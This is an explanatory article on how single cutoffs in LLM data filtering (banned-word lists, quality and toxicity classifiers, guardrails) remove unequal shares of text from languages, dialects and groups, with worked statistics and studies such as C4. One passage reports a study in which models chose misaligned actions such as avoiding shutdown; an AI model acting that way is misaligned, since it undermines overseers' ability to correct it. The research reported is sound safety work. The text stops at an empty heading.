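# How uniform data selection rules divide alignment data among languages, dialects and domains

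## How one cutoff can divide data unevenly

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write by training on a large amount of text. Its developers use selection rules to decide which of the text they collect enters the training set. A rule might be a list of banned words, a quality score with a cutoff, or a formula for how often to sample each source. Developers usually apply the same rules to all examples. A global threshold is a single cutoff applied to text in every language, dialect and subject area.

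One cutoff can affect groups of data very differently, where a group is any subset of the data, such as the texts in one language or about one community. If a quality score tends to be low for a language, a global threshold removes more of the texts in that language. If the score tends to be high, more texts pass, including bad examples that the developer wanted to remove. Nobody chose this division, but it matters for alignment, the work of getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. A model learns to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests from examples, and some groups end up with few examples or poorly checked ones.

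Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, break every selection rule into two parts. A utility function gives each example a number, and a selection mechanism turns that number into a decision, often by comparing it with a threshold. For example, a rule might keep a page if its estimated likelihood of being a Wikipedia article exceeds 0.9. A word list, such as the banned-word list used to filter the C4 web corpus, also fits this description because it in effect gives each example a score of 0 or 1.

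### Where selection happens

Developers select data at every stage of training, including pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, most of it from the web. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the whole process for a family of open models. The developers started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed 84.6% of these using rules on web addresses, length, symbols, repetition and spam, together with a classifier that kept only documents containing English. Removing duplicates cut the remainder by another three quarters, to 9.7 billion. The developers then sorted these documents into 24 topics, scored each document for quality, and computed percentiles within each topic. They therefore ranked a page about politics only against other pages about politics, and even a topic whose pages all scored low had a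 top 5%. Ranking within topics did not protect other languages in the same way, because the classifier had already removed pages without English.

After pretraining, models are trained on alignment data, which is much smaller and more deliberately chosen. Instruction examples pair a request with a good answer for the model to imitate. Preference comparisons pair two answers to the same request and mark one as better. Safety examples, which can take either form, cover requests that call for a refusal or a careful reply. For the version of Olmo 3 meant for everyday chat, Ettinger and colleagues list 2,152,112 prompts for instruction training and 259,922 for preference training. Three safety datasets supplied 110,295 of the instruction prompts and 26,671 of the preference prompts. Aya, the only source listed under "Multilingual", supplied 99,987 of the instruction prompts (4.6%) and 6,523 of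 the preference prompts (2.5%). A rule that discards 90% of a language's web pages may leave millions of pages, but the same rule applied to a few hundred safety examples leaves a few dozen.

Developers filter these later datasets too. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open model, describes using rules to remove harmful and endlessly repetitive samples from the instruction data, then using specialised models to find and remove samples with "unnatural language mixing", which left 871,000 samples. Many bilingual people routinely mix languages, so the effect on them depends on how well those models distinguish ordinary mixing from generation errors. For preference data, *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) describes two cutoffs for safety comparisons. The preferred answer must be safer than the rejected one by a minimum margin, and it must also meet an absolute safety standard.

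Alignment effort includes the alignment data, human checking and training steps that a group receives, so a count of examples measures only part of it. For example, two languages can each have 5,000 safety examples, with native speakers checking all of them in one language and nobody checking any in the other.

Much of the best evidence on uneven selection comes from pretraining text, but a pretraining filter affects alignment only indirectly, by changing the model from which alignment training starts. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) measured one such effect by comparing 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch with and without the 9.3% of pretraining data that a blocklist flagged as being about AI. The models were given scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown. On questions based on articles about AI safety,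 the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. Instruction and preference training dampened the effects of the pretraining data without erasing them. In a further comparison, between models that were also trained on synthetic documents about well-behaved AI, the gap between filtered and unfiltered versions largely disappeared after instruction and preference training. The filter selected by subject, so the experiment doesn't estimate how much alignment in a language suffers when a pretraining filter removes much of that language's text. It does give a reason not to treat the share of text a pretraining filter keeps as a measure of alignment.

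### The retention rate

The basic quantity is the share of a group's examples that a selection rule keeps. Write *s* for an example's score and *t* for the cutoff. The retention rate of group *g* is

r_g = P(s ≥ t | g),

the probability that an example scores at or above the cutoff, given that it belongs to *g*. If the group starts with n_g examples, it ends with n_g × r_g. When several rules follow one another the rates multiply, provided that each rate refers to the examples that survived the rules before it.

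Suppose scores in two groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The dominant group, which supplies most of the data, has a mean of 0, and the second group has a mean of −0.5. The developer chooses what share of the dominant group to keep and applies the resulting cutoff to both groups.

| Dominant group keeps | Cutoff | Second group keeps | Ratio of the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
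| 50% | 0 | 31% | 1.6 |
| 10% | 1.28 | 3.7% | 2.7 |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.24% | 4.2 |

The ratio keeps growing even though the gap in mean scores is half a standard deviation in every row. At a score of *s*, the dominant group's curve is higher than the second group's by a factor of e^(0.5s + 0.125), which grows without limit as *s* rises. A stricter cutoff therefore keeps only the scores where the second group is scarcest relative to the dominant group.

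Unequal starting counts compound the effect. If the dominant group begins with 1,000,000 examples and the second with 50,000, the ratio is 20 to 1 before any filtering. At the 10% cutoff, the groups keep 100,000 and about 1,870 examples, a ratio of 53 to 1. At the 1% cutoff, they keep 10,000 and about 118, a ratio of 85 to 1.

One cutoff can keep different shares of two groups even when their average scores are equal. If both groups have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 in the dominant group and 0.8 in the second, a cutoff that keeps 10% of the dominant group keeps about 5.5% of the second. A cutoff that keeps 1% of the dominant group keeps about 0.18% of the second. Comparing only average scores would not reveal this difference. Lenient cutoffs favor the second group instead. One that removes the bottom 10% of the dominant group removes only about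 5.5% of the second.

### Three causes of a small final count

A group may have little data to begin with. English accounts for nearly half of web addresses, according to the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?*, published in August 2026, while some languages with hundreds of millions of speakers have a small presence online. Safety data is even more skewed toward English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets, or 78.5%, were exclusively in English. For a low-resource language, meaning one with little digital text or labelled data, keeping every example still leaves only a few. Changing the cutoff cannot help such a language much, because it needs people to produce more examples.

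A group may also lose more examples because its examples are worse. *UPDESH* (2025) used a language model to generate instruction data in 13 languages of India. There was too much output to check by hand, so it was all filtered with the same two thresholds. An automatic language identifier had to recognise the intended language with a confidence of at least 0.75, and the word repetition ratio could not exceed 0.75. Most subsets lost less than 2% of their examples. One Urdu reasoning subset lost considerably more because its answers were too repetitive. Among the translation tasks, Assamese lost the most because the model often wrote Bengali instead. If so, the filter was right to remove those examples, since Bengali text is no use as an Assamese example. The paper suggests that the model confused the two languages because they are similar and share a script. But that similarity could also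 mislead a language identifier, so the high drop rate for Assamese alone does not show whether the model or the identifier made the mistake.

The remaining cause is a score offset, which is a difference in average score between groups whose examples are equally good. Classifiers can produce one when scoring text in a language they weren't trained on. Sabolčec, Messmer and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection*, turned an English quality classifier into a multilingual one and tested versions trained on different numbers of languages. In languages outside its training set, the classifier still scored encyclopedia-style text above ordinary web text, but its scores were lower than in the languages it was trained on. A cutoff tuned on the training languages would therefore discard good text in the others. However, a language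 model wrote the encyclopedia-style text, so if it writes less well in Basque than in French, part of any score gap between those two languages reflects a real difference in quality.

Noisier scoring of one group can raise or lower the share of its examples that pass the cutoff, even without any offset in its scores. Suppose two groups have the same true quality, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and a scorer is exact for the dominant group but makes random errors with a standard deviation of 0.75 on the other. If the errors simply add to the scores, the spread of the second group's scores grows to 1.25, and about 15% of its examples pass the 10% cutoff. Many of them pass only because of errors in their favour, so their average true quality is about 1.24, against 1.75 for the examples selected from the dominant group. If the scorer instead reports its best estimate of quality, as a well-trained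 statistical model would, it pulls uncertain scores towards the average. The same errors then shrink the spread to 0.8, and 5.5% of the second group's examples pass, as in the earlier example.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (2020), a theoretical paper, reaches a matching result for selection in general. When only a small share of candidates can pass, a rule that ignores group membership selects many more from the group whose scores vary more. Selecting equal shares from both groups requires a higher cutoff for that group. A large final count therefore doesn't guarantee that a group's data is good.

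The harm an offset does also depends on which scores the rule compares. *Patching LLM Like Software* applies two cutoffs at the preference stage, one to the margin between two answers and one to absolute safety. If both answers to a request are in the same language and the scorer adds the same amount to each, the offset cancels out of the margin but still affects the absolute safety score. A compressed scale shrinks the margin too, so a true gap of 1.0 becomes 0.8 and some valid comparisons fail. *CroCo* (2026) builds preference pairs separately in each language and relies on this distinction. Its scoring model must rank answers consistently within a language, but the scores need not mean the same thing across languages.

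### Why unequal retention does not show that a rule is wrong

A group's average score is the sum of its average quality and its offset. In the worked example, this sum is −0.5 for the second group. The group could have worse examples and an accurate scorer, equally good examples and an offset of −0.5, or slightly better examples and an offset below −0.5. All three cases produce the same scores and retention rates, so analyzing the scores alone cannot distinguish them.

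The right response, however, depends on whether the difference in scores comes from an offset or from quality. Per-group calibration adjusts scores or cutoffs so that they mean the same thing in each group. Suppose the developer gives the second group its own cutoff of 0.78, so that it also keeps 10%. If the whole difference was an offset, this correction is exact, and the newly admitted examples are as good as those in the dominant group. If the whole difference was quality, the new cutoff dilutes the data, because about 63% of the second group's retained examples now fall below the standard that the dominant group had to meet.

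Employment law and the study of fairness in machine learning have long dealt with a similar problem. According to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026), American law mostly checks for adverse impact with the four-fifths rule, under which a hiring procedure fails if it selects members of a protected group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. The retention rates in the table give ratios of 62%, 37% and 24%, which all fail this test. Rules that pass individually can also fail in combination. For example, three successive filters with a ratio of exactly 80% each give a combined ratio of 51%.

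The hiring paper pairs this ratio with the equal opportunity difference, which compares true positive rates, the share of each group's qualified candidates who are selected. Calculating it requires a true label for every candidate. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) notes that parity of selection rates ignores qualifications, while a criterion based on true positive rates takes them into account.

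In the worked example, an item counts as good if its true quality is at least 1.28. If the scorer is accurate and the groups really differ in quality, the 10% cutoff keeps every good item in both groups, so the true positive rates are equal even though the retention rates are far apart. If the groups are equal in quality but the scorer mismeasures the second group with an offset of −0.5, the cutoff keeps all of the dominant group's good items but only 37% of the second group's. The retention ratio is 37% in both cases.

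A cutoff can also be faulty when it keeps the same share of each group. Suppose the second group's examples are better, with a mean quality of 0.5, but their scores have an offset of −0.5. The scores then have the same distribution as the dominant group's, so the rule keeps 10% of each group. But about 22% of the second group's examples are good, so the rule discards more than half of the good ones.

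### Evidence that can separate quality from an offset

Separating the two requires information from outside the scores. The most direct way to get it is to give the scorer versions of the same content from several groups. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026) did this with requests and answers in 23 languages, using professional human translations. It tested language models that grade answers, a common source of scores for preference and safety data. Under one global threshold, the share of answers accepted differed by up to 43 percentage points between languages and tended to be higher for lower-resource ones. Imperfect translation is unlikely to explain this, because clumsy wording should lower a score, and English, the original, was among the lowest-scoring languages. The method is harder to apply to dialects or to text about a community, because rewriting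 a passage to change its group may also change its meaning.

Reviewers who know the language can read a sample of a group's actual examples from each side of the cutoff and judge whether the rejected ones deserved it. *From a Multilingual Streaming ASR Backbone to Kenyan-Language Systems* (2026), a report on speech recognition for Kikuyu, Dholuo and Kalenjin, offers a useful distinction for this review, between examples that are "hard but valid" and those that are invalid as training material. It warns that heavy filtering can erase dialects, rare terms and language mixing along with the errors. The report proposes review by native speakers as future work and does not measure its effect. Reviewers also bring their own standards. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, note that annotators' judgments build their own position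 into what a model learns to value, and that managers or clients often choose which values come first. If the panels for two languages don't share a standard, the review may introduce an offset of its own.

Developers can also train models on the selected data and compare how well they perform. *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection* (Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison for French web pages scored by a classifier trained only on Swedish, Danish, Norwegian and Icelandic. Its scores had a 90th percentile of only 0.027 and were generally lower than those of a baseline classifier trained on French. Both classifiers scored the same pages, so the difference came from the classifiers. Applying the baseline's cutoff to the Nordic classifier's scores would have kept less French. Yet the two classifiers ranked the pages in nearly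 the same order (a rank correlation of 0.88), and a one-billion-parameter model trained on the Nordic classifier's selection had a higher average accuracy than one trained on the baseline's.

Sabolčec and colleagues avoided the problem of differing score levels by keeping the top 10% within each language, then trained models to test the selection. Across English and 20 other languages, a one-billion-parameter model averaged 0.414 on their benchmarks when trained on data selected with the adapted educational-quality classifier, and 0.385 when trained on data that had passed only simpler filters. *FineWeb2* (2025), a multilingual web corpus, also used trained models to choose among methods for setting cutoffs for each language.

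Such tests are expensive, and fewer are available for smaller languages. For languages ranked 21st to 100th by volume of text, Sabolčec and colleagues had too few benchmarks and too little coverage in small training runs, so they compared classifier scores on synthetic and web text in eight languages. For languages beyond the top 100, they checked whether the classifier's scores correlated with grades from other language models. Such a correlation can support the classifier's ranking of texts within a language, but it cannot establish where the cutoff should go, because adding a constant to every score leaves the correlation unchanged.

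## A banned-word list: the C4 web corpus

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a large collection of English web pages. Colin Raffel and colleagues described it in 2020 and used it to pretrain a language model called T5. They built it by filtering the April 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. One filter deleted every page that contained any word from the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", a public list first made to keep offensive suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. The list contains slurs and obscenities, but also ordinary words such as "sex", so the filter removed pages of sexual health advice along with pornography.

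Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared the corpus with and without the list. Without the list, it has 395 million pages and 198 billion tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks). The final version, with the list applied, has 365 million pages and 156 billion tokens. The list removed about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text, because the removed pages were longer, averaging about 1,400 tokens against 430 for the pages that stayed.

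A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word. If each word on a page has the same small probability *p* of being on the list, independently of the others, the filter keeps a fraction (1 − p)^n of pages with *n* words. This fraction is just as sensitive to *p* as to *n*. For pages of 400 words, the filter removes about 6% if one word in 6,000 is listed, and about 41% if one in 750 is. A community that uses a few of these words casually can lose a large share of its pages even though the words are rare in its writing.

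### What the removed pages were about

Dodge and colleagues sorted a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Sixteen clusters, holding 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. The others included clusters of hate speech, but also clusters on medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming and infant care.

The researchers also searched for 22 kinds of identity mention, covering gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. They measured how strongly each was associated with removal using pointwise mutual information, log [P(mention, removed) / (P(mention) × P(removed))], which is positive when the list removes pages with the mention more often than pages in general. Mentions of sexual orientation had the highest values. Words such as "lesbian" are also common on pornographic sites, so high values alone don't show that the list is at fault. To check, the researchers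 read a random sample of 50 removed pages. They judged 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" to be inoffensive or non-sexual, including several about same-sex marriage and dating. Most of the sampled pages were therefore of the kind that the developers wanted to remove, but the percentages are rough because the sample was small.

### Removal rates by dialect

Dodge and colleagues then asked whose English the list had removed. They judged it infeasible and ethically questionable to identify each page's author, so they used a statistical model of dialect from *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (Blodgett, Green and O'Connor, 2016). The model gave each page a probability for each of four varieties of English, and the researchers assigned the page to the most probable one.

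| Variety assigned to the page | Removed | Retention rate | Ratio to White-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 42% | 58% | 0.62 |
| Hispanic-aligned English | 32% | 68% | 0.72 |
| White-aligned English | 6.2% | 93.8% | 1 |
| Other English | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0.99 |

The ratios for the first two varieties would fail the four-fifths rule used in American employment law. In the final corpus, 97.8% of pages counted as White-aligned, 0.09% as Hispanic-aligned and 0.07% as African American English.

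The list accounts for only part of that imbalance. Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, repeated the count with the same dialect model. Without the list, they found 447,032 pages in the dialect, which they call African American Language. The list removed 37% of these, leaving 280,604. Even without the list, these pages would have made up only 0.11% of the corpus. Most of the shortage must have other causes, such as what people publish on the web, what Common Crawl collects, C4's other filters, or the dialect model's failure to recognise some pages.

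### What the dialect labels can and cannot show

Blodgett and colleagues trained their model on 59.2 million tweets sent from known locations in the United States in 2013. They looked up the racial and ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood each tweet came from, and used the average over each user's tweets as a starting guess about the mix of language that user would write. The model then learned a vocabulary for each of four census categories (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian). It could depart from the starting guess when a tweet's words fit another category better, so it could identify several varieties in the same person's tweets.

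The model captures real features of the dialect. It associated the African American category with 30 of the 31 unusual spellings that linguists had linked to African American pronunciation. But African Americans and speakers of the dialect are different, though overlapping, groups. Blodgett and colleagues called the neighbourhood data a "rough proxy" for an author's likely demographics. They were also unsure what the model had learned for the Hispanic category, so the 32% in the table is harder to interpret than the 42%. The Asian category included Spanish and other foreign words and was partly a background category. Dodge and colleagues treated it as "other" English.

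The labels are less reliable on web pages than on tweets. Deas and colleagues asked three native speakers of African American Language to check texts that the model had labelled as that dialect. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts to which the model gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the others were lists of search terms or musicians' names. The 42% is therefore the removal rate for pages whose vocabulary resembles that of tweets from Black neighbourhoods, not for pages by Black authors.

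Some of the association may also come from the way it was measured. The banned words include a reclaimed slur, which Dodge and colleagues note is less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. That word probably makes the model more likely to classify a page as African American English, in which case the same word both puts the page in the group and removes it from the corpus. A detector that relied on grammar might find a lower removal rate. Deas and colleagues used such a detector for 17 grammatical constructions, but they measured how often the constructions occurred, not how many pages the list removed. All 17 were less frequent in the filtered text. Leaving out the verb "to be", as in "he running", was the most common construction before filtering and far less prominent afterwards, so the list changed the kind of African American Language in the corpus as well as the amount.

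It also removed some text that speakers of the dialect might not want a model to imitate. The native speakers rated fewer texts as inappropriate or stereotyping in the filtered version than in the unfiltered one, but they still judged 28.9% of the remaining texts inappropriate and 24.5% stereotyping. Many of these contained listed words that the writer had respelled or partly replaced with asterisks. Both percentages are unreliable because the speakers agreed little or no more than chance would produce. Their kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, was 0.19 for appropriateness and −0.02 for stereotyping.

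Dodge and colleagues recommended against using banned-word lists to build web corpora. They expected models trained on the filtered text to perform poorly for the affected communities, but they did not train models to test this. Their evidence concerns pretraining text, but a word list could damage safety data more directly, because examples that teach a model how to answer questions about sexual abuse have to mention the subject.

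### Whether later filters treat groups more evenly

Developers have tried other methods since C4's filter came out several years ago. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026; first released in 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found toxicity classifiers, website blocklists, human review and internal safety policies, along with more word lists. Recent reports tend to disclose little about how their filters work, so outside researchers can test only the filters that developers have published.

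Stranisci and Hardmeier tested seven of these filters on five samples of Common Crawl from August 2024, each with about 103,000 English pages. They searched the pages for names of people listed in Wikidata, a public database, and recorded each person's gender and origin. Their "post-colonial" category includes people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans. Each sample contained about 128,000 mentions, and two thirds were of Western men. The table gives the share of mentions each filter removed.

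| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of slurs | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective API, a toxicity classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| Classifier used for the Dolma corpus | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a toxicity classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
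| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

The toxicity classifiers removed far less than C4's list, but the relative gap in removal rates between women and men was not always smaller. The Dolma classifier removed mentions of Western women at three times the rate for Western men, compared with 1.8 times for the word list. This had little effect on the balance of the data, because the classifier kept 99.1% of the women's mentions and 99.7% of the men's. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that harm filters systematically increase the underrepresentation of women, but their figures are better evidence that the increase exists than that it is large.

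Part of the gap also reflects sexual content. Among Western women, the occupation that the harm filters removed most often was pornographic actor, which was not among the most common occupations in the unfiltered data. But the benchmark applied the word lists to single sentences, while C4 deleted whole pages, so C4's losses would have been larger. People with a Wikidata entry are an unusual group, and the test did not cover dialects or general mentions of a community.

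The last two rows of the table come from quality filters, which keep text that resembles a trusted source, in this case Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. These filters removed more mentions of men than of women, and Deas and colleagues found that 13 of 16 newer filters, including quality classifiers, favoured White Mainstream English over African American Language. The quality filters were also poor at removing toxic text. Sentences that the harm filters had flagged made up a larger share of the text after quality filtering than before. The Wikipedia filter kept 85% of all sentences and 90.5% of the flagged ones (the paper's text gives 93.5%), while the OpenWebText filter kept 55% of all sentences and 69.3% of the flagged ones.

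This comparison treats the harm filters' flags as correct, although the filters disagree. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. If many flags are mistaken, a quality filter that keeps the flagged sentences may be doing no harm.

### The 2026 audit of filters and guardrails

*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined how often such flags are justified. The researchers tested four pretraining filters: C4's word list, the Hatebase slurs, the Dolma classifier and HateBERT, a classifier trained on posts from banned Reddit communities. They also tested three guardrails, models that check prompts and answers for harmful content while a language model is in use. A developer could also use a guardrail to select training data. The researchers took 102,727 English documents from Common Crawl and extracted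 sentences that mentioned a gender or a region of origin.

The table shows how often each system flagged sentences mentioning cisgender people, transgender people and Central America.

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Central America |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 99.3% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Dolma classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 8.1% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |
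| Llama Guard 3 (guardrail) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 95.9% |
| MD-Judge (guardrail) | 33.0% | 48.1% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3Guard (guardrail) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 98.7% |

These rates are so high because Stranisci and colleagues calculated them only over the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged. A group can have a higher rate than another among flagged sentences but a lower rate among all sentences. Suppose the filters flag 100 of 10,000 sentences about one group, 77 of them because of the word list, and 1,000 of 10,000 sentences about another, 485 of them because of the list. The list's rates are then 77% and 48.5% of flagged sentences, but 0.77% and 4.85% of all sentences. The audit therefore shows that C4's list accounts for a larger share of the flags on transgender mentions than on cisgender ones, but not that a sentence about transgender people is more likely to be removed.

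The paper gives no sentence count for Central America, only a minimum of 50 for each region in the analysis and a total of 9,975 across all seventeen. The Central American sample must be larger than the minimum, because a rate above zero that rounds to 0.2% requires at least 400 sentences. But those sentences could still come from a handful of websites. If a few sites repeated the same sexual phrase alongside a nationality, the pattern would be nearly the same, with the word list flagging almost everything and the Dolma classifier very little. Without a count of the websites involved, the result is a reason to inspect those sentences but only weak evidence about text on Central America in general.

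Two undergraduate linguistics students then read 500 sentences and decided whether they would remove each one, considering the harm of both keeping and deleting it. They would have kept 88.5% of the sentences that filters flagged and 91.3% of those that guardrails flagged. One sentence they would have kept, which the Dolma classifier had flagged, described how to scrape a wart to examine it.

The 88.5% applies only to this sample, not to flagged web text as a whole. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included extra sentences on which the systems disagreed. These are likely to be more ambiguous than the pages that every system flags, so the sample probably overstates how often filters are wrong. The students agreed on 85% of their decisions, but their kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46. Two people who each answer "keep" at random five times out of six would agree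 72% of the time.

The two readers' reasons also show that they had no settled standard. They marked 41 sentences for removal because the sentences presented sex workers as commodities, but wanted to keep 22 others, including an advertisement for call girls, because deleting them would make sex workers less visible. Another pair of readers might well have removed the advertisement. Stranisci and colleagues describe the annotation as a first pass that cannot capture differences between cultures. The annotation is reasonable evidence that filters often flag text that some careful readers would keep, but it cannot establish an error rate.

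### The case for removing harmful text, and what a better filter needs

Developers still have good reason to filter. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) used a prompted language model to label three million web pages and classed 4.1% of those from Common Crawl as toxic. They also gave six open models without alignment training the openings of web passages to continue. The models produced toxic text in 26.7% of cases overall, and in 76% of cases when the opening was toxic. The researchers had cut each passage at the point where a toxic continuation was most likely, and they did not test whether filtering lowers these rates. Earlier work by Longpre and colleagues, which Stranisci and colleagues cite, found that toxicity filtering reduces unsafe output but somewhat lowers benchmark performance.

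Mendu and colleagues' labels also suggest that a word list works better on sexual content than on hate and violence. Toxic sexual content made up 2.2% of pages in Common Crawl and 0.5% in C4, while toxic content involving hate and violence made up 0.2% and 0.3%. C4's other filters also affected these shares, but the pattern fits a list made up largely of sexual vocabulary, and hateful writing often contains no banned word.

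A filter that removed pages by subject would do even worse. Mendu and colleagues separate toxic pages from "topical" ones, which discuss a harm without promoting it, such as news reports on violence or guidance on recovering from an eating disorder. In C4, topical pages outnumber toxic ones by about three to one. For hate and violence the ratio is about nine to one, so a filter that removed both kinds would delete about nine pages of reporting, history or criticism for every toxic page.

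To make this distinction, a filter has to use context to judge what a passage's author is doing. Mendu and colleagues trained a classifier, HarmFormer, for this purpose. It processes up to 1,024 tokens at a time and labels a page safe, topical or toxic in each of five categories of harm. Its F1 score on toxic pages overall was 0.85, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of toxic pages found. For hate and violence the score was only 0.51. HarmFormer found 44% of those toxic pages, and 59% of its flags were correct. Most of its false alarms were pages that reported a hateful act without endorsing it. This is a serious weakness for groups that are often targets of hatred, because much of what people write about their situation describes such acts.

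These scores may overstate the classifier's performance. The same prompted model labelled both its training data and its test set, so the scores measure agreement with that model more than with human judges. The researchers had also reduced the share of safe pages, so a larger share of the flags would be wrong on ordinary web text, where safe pages are far more common. HarmFormer covers only English, and its categories do not account for what particular cultures find offensive.

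Reclaimed slurs are even harder to filter because their meaning depends partly on who is speaking. A filter usually has only the text, and guessing the author's race would raise the ethical problem that Dodge and colleagues wanted to avoid. The filter could use the surrounding conversation to estimate whether a word is friendly or hostile, but developers would need speakers of the dialect to check its decisions.

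Another approach is to leave the classifier unchanged and set a separate cutoff for each group. *Apertus* (2025), a report on an open multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages and a filter that removes the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This is a quantile threshold, which removes the same fraction of every group. It prevents a language from losing more text just because its scores run high, but it also removes 5% from a language in which only 1% of documents are harmful. It also doesn't protect dialects within a language. If the English classifier gives higher toxicity scores to African American English, that dialect can supply far more than its share of the 5% removed from English. Setting a separate cutoff for the dialect would require a reliable way to recognise it. By the native speakers' judgments, most of the pages that would receive that cutoff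 under the model Dodge and colleagues used contain no identifiable features of the dialect.

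## Classifiers that prefer text resembling Wikipedia and books

A quality classifier takes all the words on a page into account, whereas a word list can remove a page because of a single word. Developers choose text they consider good, such as Wikipedia articles and books, and train a small model to tell it apart from random web pages. They then keep the web pages that most resemble the chosen text. OpenAI selected web pages for its 2020 language model GPT-3 this way, and developers still filter pretraining data with later versions of the method.

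### From reference text to a decision

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the GPT-3 filter from OpenAI's published description. They used 80 million words each from Wikipedia, OpenWebText and Books3, a large collection of ebooks, as good examples. They used 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages as bad examples, regardless of the pages' quality.

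The classifier is a logistic regression. It gives a weight to each word and each pair of adjacent words, positive if they are more typical of the reference text and negative if they are more typical of the web. It adds up the weights for a page and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

P(high quality) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …)).

Here x₁ measures how much the page uses the first word or pair, w₁ is its weight, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the weights until the scores separate the two sets of examples as well as possible. The replica correctly classified 91.7% of the documents held back from training.

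Despite its name, P(high quality) estimates the probability that a page came from the reference text. Suppose that, among training pages of a certain kind, R come from the reference text and W come from the web. An ideal classifier would give pages of that kind a score of R / (R + W). If there are nine times as many web recipes as reference recipes, a good recipe and a bad one with similar wording both score 0.1.

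Developers use these scores to select pages in several ways, which *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) lists for well-known models and datasets. RedPajama, an open training corpus, used a cutoff of 0.25 with a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites. OpenAI sampled pages according to their scores, so a low-scoring page still had some chance of entering the data. How strict a cutoff is depends on the classifier. Among the web pages tested in *AboutMe*, the top tenth began at a score of 0.19 for the GPT-3 replica, 0.38 for a classifier trained on pages that Wikipedia cites, and 0.06 for one trained on Wikipedia itself.

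### Which school newspapers scored higher

To find out whose writing the GPT-3 filter would keep, Gururangan and colleagues used the replica to score articles whose origins they could trace. They collected 910,000 articles that 1,410 American high school newspapers had published between 2010 and 2019. For 968 of the schools, they estimated how the average score varied with each feature of the school and its area, holding the others constant. The table shows the statistically significant associations, in points on a scale from 0 to 100.

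| Difference between two schools | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Fully urban county instead of fully rural | +6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a college degree | +0.6 |
| Home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

Most of these differences are small, but they add up. Suppose one school is in a fully urban county and another is in a fully rural one, and the urban school has four times as many students, nearby homes worth four times as much, and 30 percentage points more college graduates in its area. The estimates imply a gap of about 12 points between their average scores. Still, all the features together explain only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores.

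It is less clear from the study which features matter. When the researchers added the racial make-up of each school, the share of Black students had no significant association with the score, and home values were no longer significant. When they instead added the Republican share of the 2016 presidential vote, it had a strong negative association with the score, and neither rural location nor home values remained significant. Rural areas tend to vote Republican, so these data cannot separate rural location from Republican vote share well.

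Nobody graded the school articles independently, so the gap could partly reflect better editing at schools with more resources. It could also reflect what the students wrote about, because the comparison of locations did not adjust for subject. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Each doubling of length raised the score by 9 points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered it by 5. One article about a Nike advertisement featuring the football player Colin Kaepernick scored 0.99, and a chatty profile of a student about to graduate scored 0.001.

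### How the scores compare with human judgments

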